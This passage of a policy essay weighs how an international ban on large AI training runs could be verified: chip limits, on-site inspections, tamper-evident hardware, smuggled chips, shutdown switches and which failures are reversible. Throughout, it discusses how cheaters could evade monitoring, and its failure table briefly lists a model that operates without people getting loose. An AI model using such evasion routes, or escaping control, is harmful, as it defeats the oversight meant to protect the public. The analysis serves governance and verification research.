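| 32,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The large run would almost certainly fail this check, but the run at the MIRI limit would probably pass unless inspectors sampled more heavily. Sampling one chip in 100 would require 10,000 detailed examinations for every million chips. Aarne and Petrie also point out that someone trying to extract a powerful model from protected hardware might need to compromise only one device, which a sample would almost always miss.

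These figures assume that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it and that the compromised chips are on the register. A developer could also finish a 90-day training run between two updates of the register, which is one reason the draft requires continuous on-site checks as well.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect. According to Ansari, detectors can pick up nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. The nuclear regime also took decades to build and still has gaps. Inspectors can track down and remove diverted uranium, while a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

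### What inspectors would do

Scher and colleagues do not trust the security of today's chips, so they think large clusters would at first have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. Bank security modules were safe mainly because bank staff watched over them, which suggests that supervision can make up for weak hardware.

Under the draft, an inspection team should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, and would also use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips had done, and the technical body could rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched. It could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster links than inference does. Inspectors can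 see and test a slow cable, unlike a limit in firmware.

Software can help identify which activity deserves a closer look. Ansari reports that programs trained on records from one computing centre correctly identified AI training 95% of the time, using signs such as power use and memory traffic. But no one has systematically tested such programs against operators who try to disguise their work.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are switched on and off. An owner would have to explain any gaps in the log, which would make it harder to secretly take a chip away and tamper with it. Inspectors would also pick registered chips at random and check that the owner still had them.

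Inspections this intrusive have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces hundreds of times in the first few years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals can accept invasive monitoring despite deep mistrust.

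Earlier arms treaties also left gaps where verification was intrusive or difficult. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving a former missile plant, but Scher and colleagues note that it did not let them inside. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. The MIRI draft makes a similar concession by giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites and using more automated checks there instead. That may be necessary to get any agreement, but it relies most on the least mature technology at the sites where a cheating government would feel safest.

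If no method of checking a cluster gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors from a rival state could then confirm that the chips had no power. This is the only limit considered here that does not depend on the chip's security, since a chip without power cannot train anything. It is also the most expensive, because the owner would lose all use of the hardware, including for running existing models. According to *The Closing Window*, this loss would make restraint considerably more costly. Governments would therefore have a strong incentive to accept weaker checks.

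### States, old chips and hidden weaknesses

Sceptics doubt that any of this would hold against a government. A state can order its chipmakers and intelligence services to help, forbid technicians to talk, and close a site on grounds of national security. The guards around a secret cluster would be working for the violator, unlike the soldiers who protect nuclear weapons and their coded locks.

The next problem is that millions of AI chips have already been sold without such a limit. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips would remain a risk even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the risk depends on how many chips nobody is monitoring, not on their share of the total. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 900 at the MIRI limit.

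Aarne and Petrie propose using chipmakers' records to take a census of chips, then having owners return some of them to have protection added. Scher and colleagues think this could take one or two years, compared with perhaps four for new chips to replace old ones, but only if governments already know where the chips are. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Built-in limits can't stop the use of hidden chips that lack them, so enforcement would depend on finding those chips.

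A state might also tamper with the new chips before anyone installs them. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each rival bloc in the factories, sending finished chips to randomly chosen testing centres and giving each customer a random mix of chips. A saboteur would then have to alter a production line unnoticed, steer the altered chips to a friendly testing centre and hope that none were selected for detailed imaging. That sounds very difficult, and Aarne and Petrie are probably right that attackers would look for an easier route.

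Random sampling does little against a weakness in the approved design, because every device would contain it and inspectors would conclude that each one matched the plans. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and they recommend that rival countries review a design together and justify every choice. Such a review is realistic for a small guarantee processor, but much less so for an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

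Some critics object to relying on chips at all. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises governments to assume that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and to use several layers, which could include compute thresholds. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that new methods of training across many sites make runs harder to detect and shut down. If those methods catch up with ordinary training, a violator will no longer need one big building, and supporters of limits on training will lose much of their best argument.

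### Would controlling AI mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes what Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. In *It's just distributed computing*, he argues that "artificial intelligence" is a varied set of applications rather than a single technology, and that these applications run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He argues that anyone who wants authority over what AI can do must control all four, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". In an earlier version of the argument, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he also says that proposals to govern AI tend to be infeasible, or to centralise power in ways that could backfire on their supporters. Mueller would regulate particular uses instead.

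To ban large AI training runs today, governments could restrict AI chips without controlling computing in general. Scher and colleagues point out that these chips are easy to tell apart from phone processors and other chips because they have large high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for matrix multiplication. Only a few companies make them, and the MIRI draft would not restrict home computers.

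Mueller's argument becomes stronger as training gets more efficient. The proposed remedies for weakening thresholds include restricting research (control of software), monitoring internet traffic for signs of distributed training (control of networks), and inspecting training data, which could include looking for distillation. Together with the limits on chips, these cover all four parts of Mueller's system. A ban that began with a few thousand large clusters could therefore expand towards the system he describes, unless it also slowed the efficiency gains that weaken the thresholds.

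Mueller's alternative, regulating particular uses of AI, can deal with a biased hiring program or an unsafe car. But it doesn't address the fear that a superintelligent system's general ability could be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Whether his approach is enough depends on whether that fear is justified, which can't be determined from the security of chips.

### China questions Nvidia about back doors

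Even a technically perfect limit works only if governments are willing to have it in their data centres. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington again allowed H20 sales to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator asserted that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down its chips. TRT World reported that the regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' demand for tracking in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act.

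A summons of this kind is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. China may also have had commercial motives, because it is investing heavily in its own chipmakers, which benefit if customers distrust Nvidia. But a proposal in Congress was enough to cast doubt on a chip already on sale, whether or not it had a back door.

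Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door that would let someone control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that such features should never exist because they create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It argued that phone features such as remote wiping are different because they are optional and the user controls them.

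Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and the post does not distinguish secret back doors from publicly known limits. Its historical example, the Clipper chip, also fits poorly, because the flaw Blaze found let users escape government access but did not let outsiders in. But the warning about single points of failure applies to publicly known limits too. A signing key could be stolen, and anyone able to block new licences could stop legitimate work on a vast number of chips.

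The company's credibility is part of the problem. According to Newsroom America, it privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could build in tracking, which goes further than anything it has said publicly. That should reassure American legislators who want tracking, but it would also give the Chinese regulator more reason to worry.

### Who would hold the switch?

If the United States could remotely shut down chips in Chinese data centres, it would have power over a large part of China's economy, which it could use in a trade dispute unrelated to a ban. Ansari therefore rates remote shutdown as politically speculative, even though engineers could probably build it, and notes that the IAEA has no power to turn off a country's reactors. Control over chips could also be abused domestically. Large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors and academic researchers, and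 an authoritarian government might cut off its critics' access.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Only readers who think superintelligence is realistic will find this persuasive.

Several proposals would divide control of the switch. A licence could require digital signatures from all or most of a group of governments, similar to the rule that no one person can launch a nuclear weapon. A thief would then need several keys instead of one. According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype or worked out who should sign or what happens if a government does not respond.

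Whether chips run or stop by default matters as much as the number of signatures required. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have a veto in the council that could disable chips. If chips kept running unless the council voted to stop them, either country could veto action against its own violations. If chips stopped unless both countries renewed their licences, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. A majority vote in a larger group would avoid both outcomes, but both countries would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

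Rival blocs could also each supply part of the protective hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that would lock if the processors' outputs ever differed. The device could also have two enclosures, one inside the other, each made by a different bloc. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the protection might raise its cost from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. That is more than they guessed developers would tolerate under ordinary regulation, but less than the 20% they thought possible with high-level support.

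This design would stop a bloc from secretly exempting its own chips, because the other bloc's processor would give a different answer. Countries outside the two blocs would still have to trust them not to collude. Either bloc could also lock the other's devices by making its own processor give wrong answers, so the fear of a shutdown would remain. A system that only reports violations avoids that fear, which is another argument for using tamper-evident chips and inspectors instead of a remote switch.

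### Which failures could governments reverse?

Some part of any such system will probably fail, so it matters which failures governments could recover from. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) rates 15 ways of losing control over AI development by how hard they would be to reverse. The table groups these ratings.

| Rating | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter or punish violations; AI companies gain too much political influence |
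| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; international politics changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training becomes more efficient; a new approach needs far less compute or gets more from inference; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; a model that can operate without people gets loose |

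A defeated chip limit is thus among the easier failures to repair. If governments stop trusting the monitoring, they can send in more inspectors, demand to see everything the chips are running, or have the chips switched off. Missing chips are harder because someone has to find them first. Barnett suggests that the widespread dispersal of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible, a more pessimistic view than the rating in the table.

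But the same analysis lists the training of a dangerous model as a possible result of subverted monitoring, and such training is almost impossible to undo. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a broken limit and stop the work before the violator finishes training, which gives them at most 90 days in the example of a 90-day run.

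The ratings are Barnett's judgement alone, and he also helped write the MIRI draft, which would benefit from early action. His reasoning about copies and missing chips is still convincing. It suggests that governments unsure about a ban should start by tracking chips, since they can strengthen weak monitoring later but may never find chips they have lost track of. Barnett recommends location checks that owners cannot turn off, and renting chips to small customers through the cloud instead of selling to them.

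Experiments could settle some of the dispute between supporters and sceptics. Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if a purpose-built chip survived years of well-funded attacks, including by government laboratories, and if the cheapest successful attack cost more per chip than the chip itself. A pilot scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's data centres would answer part of the political objection.

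Supporters should lose confidence if someone finds a class break in such a chip, if distributed training catches up with the leading companies, if a model trained below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, or if a large cluster is found to have run unnoticed for months. Barnett warns that there may be no clear sign before governments pass a point of no return, so they might learn some of this too late. Even without a treaty, governments could test the crucial assumption that hidden clusters can be found quickly, by having one agency set up 320 chips at an undisclosed site and timing how long another takes to find them.
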